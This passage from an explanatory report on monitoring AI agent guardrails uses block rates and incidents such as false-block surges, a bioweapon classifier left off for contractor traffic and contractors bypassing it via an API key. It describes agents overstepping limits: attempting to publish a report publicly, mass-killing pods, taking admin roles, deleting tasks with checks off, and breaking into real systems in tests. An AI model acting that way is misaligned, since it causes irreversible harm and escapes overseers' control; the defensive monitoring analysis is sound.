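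Without the 250 blocks from the update and the 160 from the three accounts, the week would have had 710 blocks, or 5.1%. The old baseline is therefore still valid, and raising it to 8% would have hidden both problems.

### Surges of false blocks

Several published incidents resemble the hotel's faulty update, though some involve ordinary web filters rather than agents. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model blamed an updated classifier for a surge in false positives. The evidence is user complaints, which can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs, because people whose requests go through have no reason to complain.

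Origo's *Ok nélkül letiltott 8 ezer felhasználót a népszerű csevegőprogram* (2026) reports that Discord, a chat service, wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over two months in 2026. Its system compares uploads with databases of known harmful content, and it mistook chessboards, spreadsheets and game textures for such content. A human moderator was supposed to check each match, but a bug made the system ban the accounts immediately. The wrong bans averaged about 130 a day, which might not stand out on such a large platform. You also can't tell from a count of bans that the human check has disappeared, because the count includes both correct and mistaken bans.

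DNSFilter, whose service blocks dangerous websites, classified some valid sites as malicious in May 2026 and fixed the problem by returning to an earlier version. Its *Investigating Incorrect Domain Classification* (2026) notes that the fault didn't affect the service's availability. A monitor that measured only availability would have missed it.

False blocks can also rise without an update, if legitimate traffic starts to match an old rule. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes rules that the company added during past abuse and left in place. These rules later blocked legitimate visitors who weren't logged in. Only 0.5% to 0.9% of requests that matched a suspicious pattern were blocked, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those blocks were mistakes. GitHub found the cause by investigating users' reports.

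GitHub's rules began as a response to attacks, but there seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which an attack on an agent was first noticed as a rise in blocks. Companies may not publish attacks that their guardrails stopped. Or successful attacks may cause few blocks, which would make the block rate a poor way to find them. The published cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

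### Harm behind an ordinary count

The clearest case of a silent guardrail is at Anthropic, where classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so a count of blocks or flags would have been zero whatever the contractors asked.

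Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap in protection was serious but isn't known to have caused harm, although staff didn't read the conversations the model left unflagged.

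*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the incident, recommends regularly sending requests that a filter should block, to check that it still works. These test requests have to take the same route as real traffic. If Anthropic had sent them directly to the classifier, the classifier would probably have blocked them for all eleven months, because the fault was that the contractors' traffic never reached it.

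Actual misuse occurred on the same platforms. A few contractors obtained an API key, which gives software access to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of Anthropic's most capable models without its blocking biological classifiers, and they did. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The blog post also describes an agent that deleted many tasks while running with permission checks switched off. Staff couldn't determine its intent because logs were missing. Neither case would have changed a block rate, because no check was in place to block anything.

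Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, suggests comparing guardrail decisions with what happened afterwards. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, he points out that an agent can return technically successful responses and still cause harm. His company looks at tool calls and policy decisions alongside security incidents, rollbacks (returns to an earlier version) and corrections by staff. At the hotel chain, a sudden increase in staff discount code use could have exposed the attack even if the block rate had stayed at 5%.

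### Blocks that matter at any rate

One additional block among 2,000 requests raises the block rate by 0.05 percentage points, which no chart would notice. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude Code that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units in which a computing cluster runs software). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of unfinished training jobs.
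- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

Claude took each of these actions while pursuing a legitimate task, with no attacker involved. After each block, it either found a safer way or asked the user. Before auto mode, similar mistakes got through. Anthropic's internal incident log lists cases in which an agent deleted remote code branches or uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

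Severe blocks need individual review because one such action can do more harm than thousands of off-topic questions, yet it adds no more to the block rate than one of them. A block may also be a sign that similar actions got through. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overstepping actions in Anthropic's test. If that rate held generally, about one such action would go ahead for every five the classifier blocked. A reviewer should therefore check what the user had asked for, what the agent did after the block, and whether it had tried something similar earlier where no check ran.

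Some actions are dangerous enough that no classifier should be able to approve them. Anthropic classes sending code or secrets to outside destinations as a hard deny, which auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard deny rules. Soft denies are weaker because a developer's own "allow" rule can override an organization's soft deny, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends administrator-controlled permission rules, which take effect before the classifier. Blocks from those rules won't appear in a count of classifier denials, so an operator has to collect them separately.

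Repeated blocks also deserve attention, whatever the overall rate. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Anthropic's engineers describe this as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

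Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, three particular actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. Twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions on average. Something is therefore causing the blocks repeatedly, and someone should find out whether it is the agent or the settings.

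The pause works only if someone is there to respond. In an automated run without a way to ask for approval, current versions of Claude Code refuse the action and let the agent continue. Anthropic's earlier article said the run would end. The count also leaves out some denials, such as when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request. A company that runs agents overnight should therefore set its own alert for repeated denials.

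These cases show that an agent can attempt a mass deletion or an upload to a public site, but not how often this happens. Anthropic doesn't say how many blocks it chose the three examples from, or how many actions the classifier checked in that time. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) likewise presents only some of its cases of misuse. Companies choose which incidents to publish from among those they noticed.

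Even a published total may not help. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had broken into real systems. The commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, a US congressman who had asked Anthropic about the incidents wrote that the company hadn't fully explained which models, period and types of test the runs covered, or whether these were the only incidents. Without those answers, that rate can't be applied to any other agent.
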